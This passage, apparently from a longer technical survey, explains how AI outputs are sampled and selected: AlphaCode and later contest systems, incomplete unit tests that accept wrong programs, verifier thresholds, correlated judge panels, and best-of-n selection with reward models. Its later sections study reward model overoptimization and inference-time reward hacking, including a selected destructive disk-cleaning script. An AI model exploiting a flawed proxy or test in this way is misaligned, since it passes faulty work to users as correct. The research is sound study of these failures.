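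Clustering raised the largest model's solve rate at every sample size on the 117 problems:

| Samples per problem | Example tests only | Example tests and clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Clustering 100,000 samples worked as well as drawing a million without clustering. For a smaller model, clustering made no clear difference with 1,000 samples but added about four percentage points with a million. At that model's average pass rate, only about six of 1,000 programs would pass the example tests, so AlphaCode could submit them all without choosing among them.

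Without a filter, sampling more programs did not raise AlphaCode's solve rate, because ten random picks from a million programs are no better than ten samples. Filtering with the example tests helps a lot even without clustering. Li and colleagues cite results for Codex on the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark. Submitting five unfiltered programs solved 9.7% of the problems. Using the example tests to choose five from 1,000 solved 24.5%, almost as many as submitting all 1,000, which solved 25.0%. However, the benchmark's own tests accept many wrong programs.

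The limit of ten submissions hurt AlphaCode more on harder problems. Without the limit, its average rank on Codeforces improved from the top 54.3% to the top 48.8%, even after penalties for wrong submissions. It used an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem, up from 2.4. Some of its correct programs must therefore have been well below tenth place in its ranking of candidates.

### AlphaCode 2

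Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode built on Gemini Pro, a much stronger language model. AlphaCode 2 sampled only in C++, but it spread its samples over several versions of the model and gave each sample a random temperature. It also added a scoring model that estimated how likely each program was to be correct, and it submitted the highest-scoring program from each of the ten largest clusters.

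With up to a million samples per problem, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 recent contest problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. About 5% of its programs passed the example tests, leaving an average of 50,000 per problem. Filtering by the example tests therefore accounted for 4.3 bits of selection, and choosing ten of the survivors accounted for another 12.3.

AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples to match the original with a million. This 10,000-fold reduction means the filter had to supply about 13 fewer bits of selection. Most of the reduction probably came from better proposals rather than the scoring model. If 5% of 100 programs pass the example tests, only five are left, and AlphaCode 2 can submit them all.

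A better filter still improved the results. When human programmers specified extra properties that a solution should have, they and AlphaCode 2 together ranked above the 90th percentile, compared with the 85th for AlphaCode 2 alone.

### Contest programming since AlphaCode

Choosing which programs to submit limited the score of OpenAI's o1-ioi, a model specialized for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, gives partial credit for solving easier versions called subtasks, and allows up to 50 submissions per problem. For the 2024 problems, o1-ioi sampled 10,000 programs per subtask and chose among them with a complicated hand-designed procedure. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), it scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362 with 10,000.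 A later model, o3, passed the gold-medal threshold with 50 submissions per problem, chosen from 1,000 samples. It had learned in training to check its work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing the outputs.

Cluster size can also be a poor guide on hard problems. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, sampled 5,000 programs per subtask from an open model for the 2025 IOI. Choosing by cluster size scored 299.9 points, while choosing at random scored 300.1. Ranking clusters by their wins in a tournament, where the model repeatedly compared programs from two clusters and picked the better one, raised the score to 446.8, enough for a gold medal.

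Cluster size probably failed partly because correct programs were too rare to form large clusters. Samadi and colleagues removed only programs that failed to compile or produced no output, whereas AlphaCode's example tests removed most wrong programs before clustering.

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a program had to pass every hidden test to count. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. Its first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the hardest took nine submissions, according to a statement by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad quoted on Simon Willison's blog. GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit.

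Google's system solved ten problems. Lin and Cheng (2025) explain in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that several copies of Gemini proposed solutions, ran tests and then improved their programs using all the attempts. Neither account gives the number of candidates. OpenAI's 20 submissions therefore show that its final choices were good, but not how much selection came before them.

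In July 2026, another OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, as Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as a model with a small harness for using more computing power during the contest. The system solved one of the hardest problems only after about three hours and several failed attempts.

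The developers of a system from Nvidia have disclosed far more about its sampling. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, ran it unofficially during the 2026 IOI, under the same limits on time and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 points, against 498.3 for the top human. For each problem, the system worked in up to five rounds:

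1. The model wrote 200 programs, or 1,000 in the last round.
2. The system submitted ten of them. In the first four rounds it chose programs that differed from one another, and in the last it ranked them by running them on generated inputs.
3. The model saw the scores for each subtask, along with some of the earlier programs, before writing the next batch.

This makes at most 1,800 programs for 50 submissions, or 36 per submission (5.2 bits). AlphaCode's largest runs sampled 100,000 per submission (16.6 bits). The Nvidia system also used the hidden tests to improve its proposals, whereas AlphaCode wrote all its programs before submitting any. On the 2025 problems, a general version of the system improved from 344 points after one round to 502 after five, though some of that gain would have come from the extra submissions alone. The system still needed a lot of computing power, using up to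 760 GPUs (AI chips) during the 2026 contest.

### Cheap ranking before a costly check

All of these systems use easily obtained information to decide which programs to submit when submissions are limited. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) analyses a version of this problem in which each check uses resources but the number of checks has no fixed limit. Generating and scoring a candidate uses c units, verifying one uses v, and the search continues until a candidate passes.

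Suppose c is 1 and v is 100. The quick score marks 2% of candidates as promising, and half of those are correct. Of the rest, 0.1% are correct. Verifying every candidate takes 101 units per draw and succeeds 1.1% of the time, so the search takes about 9,200 units on average. Verifying only the promising ones takes an average of 3 units per draw and succeeds 1% of the time. This reduces the average total to 300 units because the search verifies far fewer candidates, even though it generates slightly more.

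Dughmi and colleagues prove that the cheapest policy verifies a candidate only if its chance of passing is above a break-even value. If starting again with a new candidate costs C on average, a successful check saves C. A check with a chance h of succeeding is therefore worthwhile when

h × C > v, or h > v/C

In the example, the break-even value is 100/300, or one in three. Promising candidates are above it and the rest are far below. If a check took only 0.01 units, the break-even value would fall to about 0.01%, and verifying every candidate would use the fewest resources. A ranker is therefore most useful when checking a candidate takes far more resources than generating one.

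These probabilities are unknown in a real search. Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm, ADAP, needs only the ranking, and assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. It works in rounds with growing budgets, each time generating more candidates, ranking all the unchecked ones and verifying those at the top. The search usually ends after a few small rounds on easy problems and continues with more samples and checks on hard ones.

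ADAP's average cost is provably at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge of the probabilities. This bound is loose, but on LiveCodeBench, ADAP's cost was 5.5 times lower than that of the lowest-cost fixed plan that solved every problem for which the samples included a correct program. A fixed plan with the same average cost as ADAP succeeded in only 88% of trials.

As with AlphaProof's network, a ranker that favours wrong programs makes the search use more compute but can't make it return a program that fails the final check.

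## Incomplete unit tests as the filter for generated code

Every program AlphaCode submitted still had to pass the contest's hidden tests, so a wrong program used up a submission but did no further harm. Programmers outside contests rarely have a second check like this. They may well use a program that passes the tests they have, even if it contains mistakes.

One HumanEval problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen, an early code-writing model, produced a program that does this but also converts every number to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. The original tests use only whole numbers, so the program passes them all.

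### Weak models and weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often such programs get through. They used the original tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, as the verifier. They then ran the accepted programs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks, and counted a program as correct only if it passed those too. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, sampled at a temperature of 0.8.

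The less accurate a model was on single samples, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the bigger test suites, and the relationship was nearly linear across models from several companies. Stroebl and colleagues mostly call this share the "false positive rate". It equals one minus the precision and differs from f, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong program.

Since precision is the ceiling on repeated sampling, a weak model cannot match a single attempt by a strong one, on any budget, if

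P(strong model's program is correct) > P(weak model's program is correct, given that it passes the tests)

Suppose the strong model is right 85% of the time, and 80% of the weak model's accepted programs are right. The weak model then can't exceed 80% accuracy, even with unlimited samples. Several of the models tested could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct, and the difference between weak and strong models was larger on these tasks. The wrong programs also tended to be less readable; for example, they followed instructions about naming and comments less often.

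Of the models in this experiment, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and others, such as Vicuna and CodeGen, are older and much weaker. The inequality applies to any pair of models, but the measured gaps may not carry over to current ones. Incomplete tests still let through many wrong programs from newer systems. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 11,041 code changes from 30 leading systems that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

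### Why late successes deserve less trust

If 50 programs for a problem fail and the next one passes, that program is less likely to be correct than one that passed on the first try. Precision is the same on every draw for any single problem, but the searcher doesn't know how hard the problem is. Each failure is evidence that p is low, in which case a larger share of the accepted programs are wrong.

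Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They treat 58% of the problems as easy, with an 87% chance that a program is correct, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following chances for each attempt, if all the earlier attempts failed the tests:

| Attempt | Passes and is correct | Passes but is wrong | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
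|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 18.6% | 42% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 21.2% | 58% |
| 4 | 13.3% | 21.7% | 62% |

One failure raises the chance that the problem is hard from 42% to 83%, and two failures raise it to 97%. The share of wrong programs then levels off at 63%, the share for hard problems.

That share would keep rising if some problems were nearly impossible. Suppose that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the search starts, and that the tests accept all correct programs. For a given p, the tests reject N − 1 programs and then accept a correct one with probability

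((1 − f)(1 − p))^(N − 1) × p

For a search that ends with a wrong program, f(1 − p) replaces the final p. Averaging both expressions over all values of p and dividing gives a simple result:

odds that the accepted program is wrong = fN to 1

If f is 5%, the odds are 1 to 20 on the first attempt, 1 to 1 on the 20th, and 5 to 1 on the 100th.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that the risk rises with N under the same assumptions and measure it on mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B answered each problem up to eight times, and the verifier checked only whether the final answer matched the reference. The researchers sorted the problems into three groups by how many attempts it took to get an accepted answer. Three mathematics PhDs reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group a solution came from, and two language models reviewed 1,000 per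 group.

| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to human experts | Wrong, according to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wrong, according to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, chance could explain the difference between 28% and 35%, but hardly the one between 28% and 49%. The first group leaves out problems where both of the first two answers passed, so the error rate on the easiest problems is probably below 28%. The language models' error counts followed the same trend but were at most about half the experts' counts.

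In many of these errors, faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that such solutions occurred across a range of models and sampling methods, and that drawing more samples did not reduce the problem.

### How many attempts are worth making

If a correct program is worth 1, another attempt makes sense only while the odds that a passing program is correct exceed the penalty for a wrong one. In the Llama example, the odds are about 5 to 1 on the first attempt, 1.4 to 1 on the second and 0.7 to 1 on the third. The search should therefore stop after two attempts if the penalty is 1, stop after one if it is 4, and not start if it is 6. These limits apply even if computing is free.

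Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit on attempts was similarly low in their HumanEval data. They put each task's 200 programs in 1,000 random orders and calculated the average reward at each limit. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

With low penalties, the best limit on attempts varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. It rose slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so they could use many more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also don't say what the penalty should be in practice, because it depends on how the program is used. For example, the harm from a bug in security software could far outweigh the program's benefit.

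### Choosing a threshold or taking the top score

Unit tests usually give a pass or a fail, but some verifiers give a score, such as a language model's rating of an answer from 0 to 10. The searcher can then choose the threshold for accepting an answer. A stricter threshold lowers f, the chance of accepting a wrong answer, but usually also lowers t, the chance of accepting a correct one. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting t against f for every threshold. The strictest thresholds are at the bottom left, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, and the most lenient are at the top right.

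*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this curve to compare threshold selection with top-score selection. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and the verifier gives a high score to 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and a low score to the rest.

- **Threshold selection:** Drawing until an answer gets a high score takes 1.7 draws on average, and the result is correct 75% of the time.
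- **Top-score selection:** Drawing two answers and returning the one with the higher score, with ties broken at random, gives a correct answer only 65% of the time.

Top-score selection does worse because it makes a second draw even when the first answer has a high score, and makes no third draw when both scores are low. Its accuracy is 74% with five draws and approaches 75% as the number of draws grows.

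Dorner and colleagues prove that threshold selection is at least as accurate as top-score selection for the same average number of draws if the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right. In that case, a stricter threshold never lowers precision. But top-score selection has the practical advantage of using a fixed number of draws, which it can make all at once, while threshold selection has to check each answer before deciding whether to draw another.

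With enough draws and a strict enough threshold, both methods approach the same accuracy:

limit = mp / (mp + 1 − p)

Here m is the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom-left end. It is the rate at which correct answers get the very highest scores, divided by the same rate for wrong answers. If p is 20%, a slope of 4 gives a limit of 50% and a slope of 16 gives 80%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%. In the disk-cleaning example, the destructive script gets the highest score, so the slope and the limit are both zero.

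A short trial is a poor guide to this limit, because accuracy after a few draws depends mostly on the other end of the curve. On one grade-school mathematics question, top-score selection was almost equally accurate with several verifiers for up to three draws, but its accuracy differed greatly between them after that. Across the whole GSM8K test set, two verifiers of different sizes also did equally well at first and then diverged. When both methods used the same number of draws, threshold selection also did better than top-score selection on GSM8K and MATH500, but top-score selection caught up as the number of draws increased.

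A strict verifier can be valuable when generating more candidates takes little compute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one language model, used as a verifier on MATH-500, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A specialized scorer, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If half of all answers were correct, filtering could raise accuracy to at most 71% with the first verifier and 97% with the second. The rates come from different test data, so this comparison is only rough.

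### Asking more judges

Letting several judges vote can also reduce false acceptances. If each judge accepted a wrong answer 30% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, a majority of nine would accept it about 10% of the time. The reduction is often smaller than this because answers that mislead one judge often mislead others.

Iyengar gives an exact condition for when voting backfires. Let F₁ and T₁ be the chances that one judge accepts a wrong and a correct answer, and let Fₖ and Tₖ be the chances that a majority of k judges does. Voting lowers the precision ceiling if and only if

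Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

In other words, voting does harm if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

In Iyengar's example, 40% of answers are correct. Every judge accepts the same 90% of these and rejects the rest, so voting doesn't change which ones are accepted. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing, and each judge accepts these 75% of the time. Each judge accepts the other 40% only 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers. A very large panel accepts all the convincing ones and none of the others, which raises the share of wrong answers accepted to 60% and lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

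Voting can still help when it lets more wrong answers through. If each judge instead accepted any correct answer 60% of the time, a very large panel would accept every correct answer, and the ceiling would rise from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested the condition with eight language models as judges. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 15%. Going from one vote to nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, had very different effects on MATH-500 and on the science questions of GPQA:

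| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | up 5% | down 25% |
| Acceptance of correct answers | up 3% | up 7% |
| Average precision ceiling | 71.8% to 71.7% | 56.9% to 63.8% |
| Change in success rate | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

Voting lowered the ceiling on 61% of MATH-500 questions but raised it on 86% of GPQA questions. The extra votes also used computing power that could have gone into more samples. When each vote took as much computing power as one new answer, always using nine votes was never the best plan, even on GPQA.

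Using judges from different companies may not make them independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth gives

k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

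The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. At this correlation, adding more judges could never provide more than the equivalent of about 2.6 independent votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers.

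### Better tests

Developers can raise the ceiling on repeated sampling by improving the tests. In the Llama example, the ceiling on hard problems is 37%. With the same model, cutting f from 25% to 5% would raise the ceiling to 75%, and cutting f to 1% would raise it to 94%.

Yu and colleagues show how to find what a test suite misses. For each change, they first identified related code that the existing tests never ran and had a language model write tests for it. The model then wrote plausible but wrong changes that passed all the tests so far, along with new tests to catch them.

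Yu and colleagues studied an issue from the web framework Django that involved passing a database password to another program. The password had to be converted to text first, but the original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 wrong changes passed. The stronger suite included other kinds of password and rejected those changes. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for half of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They could strengthen a similar share on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

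New tests can also reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes cases where generated tests seemed to remove false positives but also failed many correct solutions. Since the ceiling depends on f/t, such tests help only if they reduce f by a larger factor than t. Yu and colleagues therefore loosened tests that required one particular fix.

Variety matters for tests as it does for judges. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) compared tests written by CodeRM-8B, a small specialized model, with tests written by the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. CodeRM's individual tests were less accurate, but 100 of them combined by vote were more accurate than 100 of Llama's. The paper suggests that CodeRM's tests may have been more diverse.

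How complete the tests need to be depends on the task. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) had experts review 216 model-repaired programs that passed the tests. They rejected four (1.9%), compared with 6.5% in a sample from LiveCodeBench, where models write programs from scratch. The paper attributes the lower rate to repairs starting from a nearly correct program, which leaves fewer places for a new mistake.

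### When the generator improves

A test suite that works well for one model may work less well for a stronger one. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this rate rose almost perfectly in step with accuracy. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs fail mostly on unusual inputs, while a weak model's often fail on ordinary ones.

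Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but the two measure different quantities, which move in opposite directions as models get stronger. Stronger models have a higher f, but a smaller share of their accepted programs are wrong because they write far fewer wrong programs. If 10% of Vicuna's programs and 85% of GPT-4o's were correct, and the tests accepted every correct program, Iyengar's rates would give precisions of 88% and 95%.

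For verifiers that give scores, Iyengar attributes the link between model strength and f to the threshold. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models let through more wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model's answers tended to get higher scores whether or not they were correct. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only nine of the 19 reward models. Pass/fail tests have no threshold to adjust, so a developer who switches to a stronger model may need to write harder tests. Iyengar advises measuring a verifier's error rates again whenever the generator changes.

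## Best-of-n selection by a learned reward model

Unit tests can check a program, but no such test exists for whether an explanation is clear or a summary is helpful. Developers instead use a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers, the reward model scores each one, and the answer with the highest score is returned. A candidate here is a complete answer, and the target is the set of answers that people would judge good after examining them carefully.

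A reward model usually starts as a language model, which its developers modify to produce a single number instead of text. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the network so that the answers they prefer get higher scores. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of answers A and B into a prediction:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

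If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that people will prefer A is 73%. With a three-point lead, it is 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions. The scores are therefore better suited to comparing answers with one another, as top-score selection does, than to setting a fixed threshold.

### How far selection can move the answers

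Selection makes high-scoring answers more likely and the rest less likely. Researchers measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected answer, they divide its probability after selection by its probability before, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the selected answers, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

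To calculate this distance for best-of-n, rank all possible answers by score and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. Selection multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by nu^(n − 1), because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

distance ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The limit is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.83 nats for n = 16 and 11.0 − 1.0 = 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

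Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the distance cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice in n tries, which is usually true of long answers.

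Best-of-n sampling stays close to the original model even when n is huge, because selection can make any answer at most n times as likely. If the model would write an answer once in a trillion tries, best-of-60,000 returns it at most about once in 17 million. For long texts, a factor of 60,000 is a small change per token. Making each token of a 100-token answer 12% more likely would raise the answer's probability by about as much.

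But even a nearby distribution can be harmful. In the disk-cleaning example, choosing the best of 10,000 scripts moves the distribution by at most 8.2 nats, yet it returns the destructive script 63% of the time.

### True quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as n grows. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of these to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The proxies then chose among answers from a language model, and the gold model scored their choices.

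As n grew, the proxies' scores for the selected answers kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the distance, and zero as the average gold score without selection, the results fit the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α measures the initial gain from selection and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that d. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 with about 150 samples. It falls to 0.66 with 60,000 samples and to zero, where selection has no benefit, with about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

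Larger proxies did better, with β falling smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

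The gold model is itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between people's recorded preferences and what they really want. Gao and colleagues also warn that different reward models may share errors, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they are.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and focused on the amount of training data. They prove that the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

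√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance allowed. Once K exceeds ln M, further selection needs more data to be useful. The benefit of data grows very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%. In the experiments, the peak gold score followed this pattern closely, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, ln M fit almost as well as its square root.

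### The winner's curse and heavy tails

Noisy playouts made the best-looking Go move seem better than it was. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out that best-of-n has the same problem. The problem is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has overestimated the item's value.

Suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of 2.5 but an average quality of 1.25. With 1,000 answers, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Half of each average score is error, because quality and error vary equally.

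The winner's curse makes the score misleading, but in this example quality still rises with n. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that simple noise can't explain the drop in quality they observed. They attribute it mainly to selected answers becoming unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

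Rare, large errors do much more damage than normal ones. The table adds two cases in which the reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly and gives the other one a large bonus unrelated to its quality. In the "equal bonuses" column, every bonus is 10 points. In the "wildly varying bonuses" column, bonuses differ so much that the largest outweighs any difference in quality.

| Answers sampled | True quality, normal errors | True quality, equal bonuses | True quality, wildly varying bonuses |
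|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| 3,000 | 2.51 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

Quality eventually recovers if the bonuses are equal, because a million samples include about 1,000 answers with the same bonus, and best-of-n selects the best of these. If the bonuses vary wildly, it selects the answer with the largest error, which is no better than a random answer.

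Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score usually comes from an ordinary answer with an enormous error, whereas with light-tailed errors it usually comes from a very good answer with some luck.

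Selecting by a threshold is often the more accurate rule when the ROC curve is concave, but it doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors, because Kwa and colleagues' proof covers threshold selection. If the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, raising the threshold brings average quality back to what it was without selection. If the errors' tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the threshold rises.

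They also show that a model trained on a heavy-tailed reward can get an enormous average score while barely changing from the original, because it only needs to write an answer with an extreme score very occasionally. Limiting how far the model moves from the original therefore doesn't guarantee good results.

The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed scores, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that their errors are light-tailed too. When the researchers searched for sequences with unusually high scores, the best one scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, and a language model would almost never have written it. However, the threshold results assume that errors are independent of quality, which is probably untrue in practice, and future reward models might have heavier tails.

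### When best-of-n is not the best rule

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how close best-of-n can get to an ideal way of answering. Their result depends on how much more likely selection has to make good answers, a factor C. (They call this coverage, but it differs from pass@N.) If a tenth of the model's answers are correct, and the ideal is to give only those, C is 10. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that

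shortfall from the ideal ≤ C/n + ε√n

where ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the language model's own answers. The first term shrinks as good answers become more likely to appear among the n samples. The second grows because selection can make badly overrated answers up to n times as likely. If C is 10 and ε is 0.01, the limit is lowest at about 160 samples, where it is 0.19. At 10,000 samples it reaches 1, which guarantees nothing.

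Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the shortfall grows this way. Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n's worst-case shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's is proportional to ε. Reducing the reward model's error ε by a factor of 1,000 would therefore reduce best-of-n's worst-case shortfall by a factor of only 100, compared with 1,000 for the best possible method. But for questions with simple right or wrong answers, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

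InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-n, uses the scores of n samples to calculate a cutoff, then accepts an answer with probability proportional to how far its score is above that cutoff. A separate setting limits how much more likely any answer can become, so drawing more samples doesn't keep increasing the effect of the reward model's errors.

They tested this on grade-school mathematics with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and up to 8,192 samples per question. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy slightly more than the new method did, by 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and they had tuned the new method's extra setting.

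### Soft selection

Khalaf and colleagues use a simpler method called soft best-of-n, which applies a softmax to the scores of the n answers and picks one at random with the resulting probabilities. At a temperature near zero, this is ordinary best-of-n, and at a very high temperature, the scores have almost no effect. A quantilizer also softens selection, by picking at random from a top share of the options.

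Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n with a proxy that was perfect except on the top 5% of answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. At the best temperature, soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. When a higher score meant lower quality across the whole range, the best setting was not to select at all.

Best-of-Poisson draws the number of answers from a Poisson distribution and returns the answer with the highest proxy score. Under a simplifying assumption about the scores, its KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible for the same average proxy score. Because the number of answers is random, its average can be adjusted finely, but this does not correct the proxy's errors.

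The main difficulty is choosing how strongly to select. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the point where stronger selection stops helping. They justify it with a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem seems to need a further condition, such as quality changing direction at most once as the proxy score rises. In the table above, quality with equal bonuses rises, falls and rises again, so an algorithm like HedgeTune could stop at the wrong turning point.

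Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, take a different approach with a method called QAlign. It aims for a fixed distribution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to

original probability × exp(score/β)

where a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. Best-of-n has no such fixed aim. Under strong assumptions, Faria and Smith show that it roughly matches this distribution with a β that shrinks as n grows. Their formula puts β at about 0.62 standard deviations of the score for n = 16 and 0.24 for n = 60,000.

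Like the method for sharpening whole answers, QAlign repeatedly has the language model rewrite an answer from a random position onward, then randomly accepts or rejects the new version. In QAlign, the probability of acceptance depends on the change in score and length.

If β is 1 and the new answer is the same length as the current one, QAlign always accepts a higher-scoring answer and accepts one that scores a point lower 37% of the time. Accepting some drops lets it move away from an answer that only scores better than its close variants. At the end, it takes a majority vote over the collected answers or picks the one most similar to the rest.

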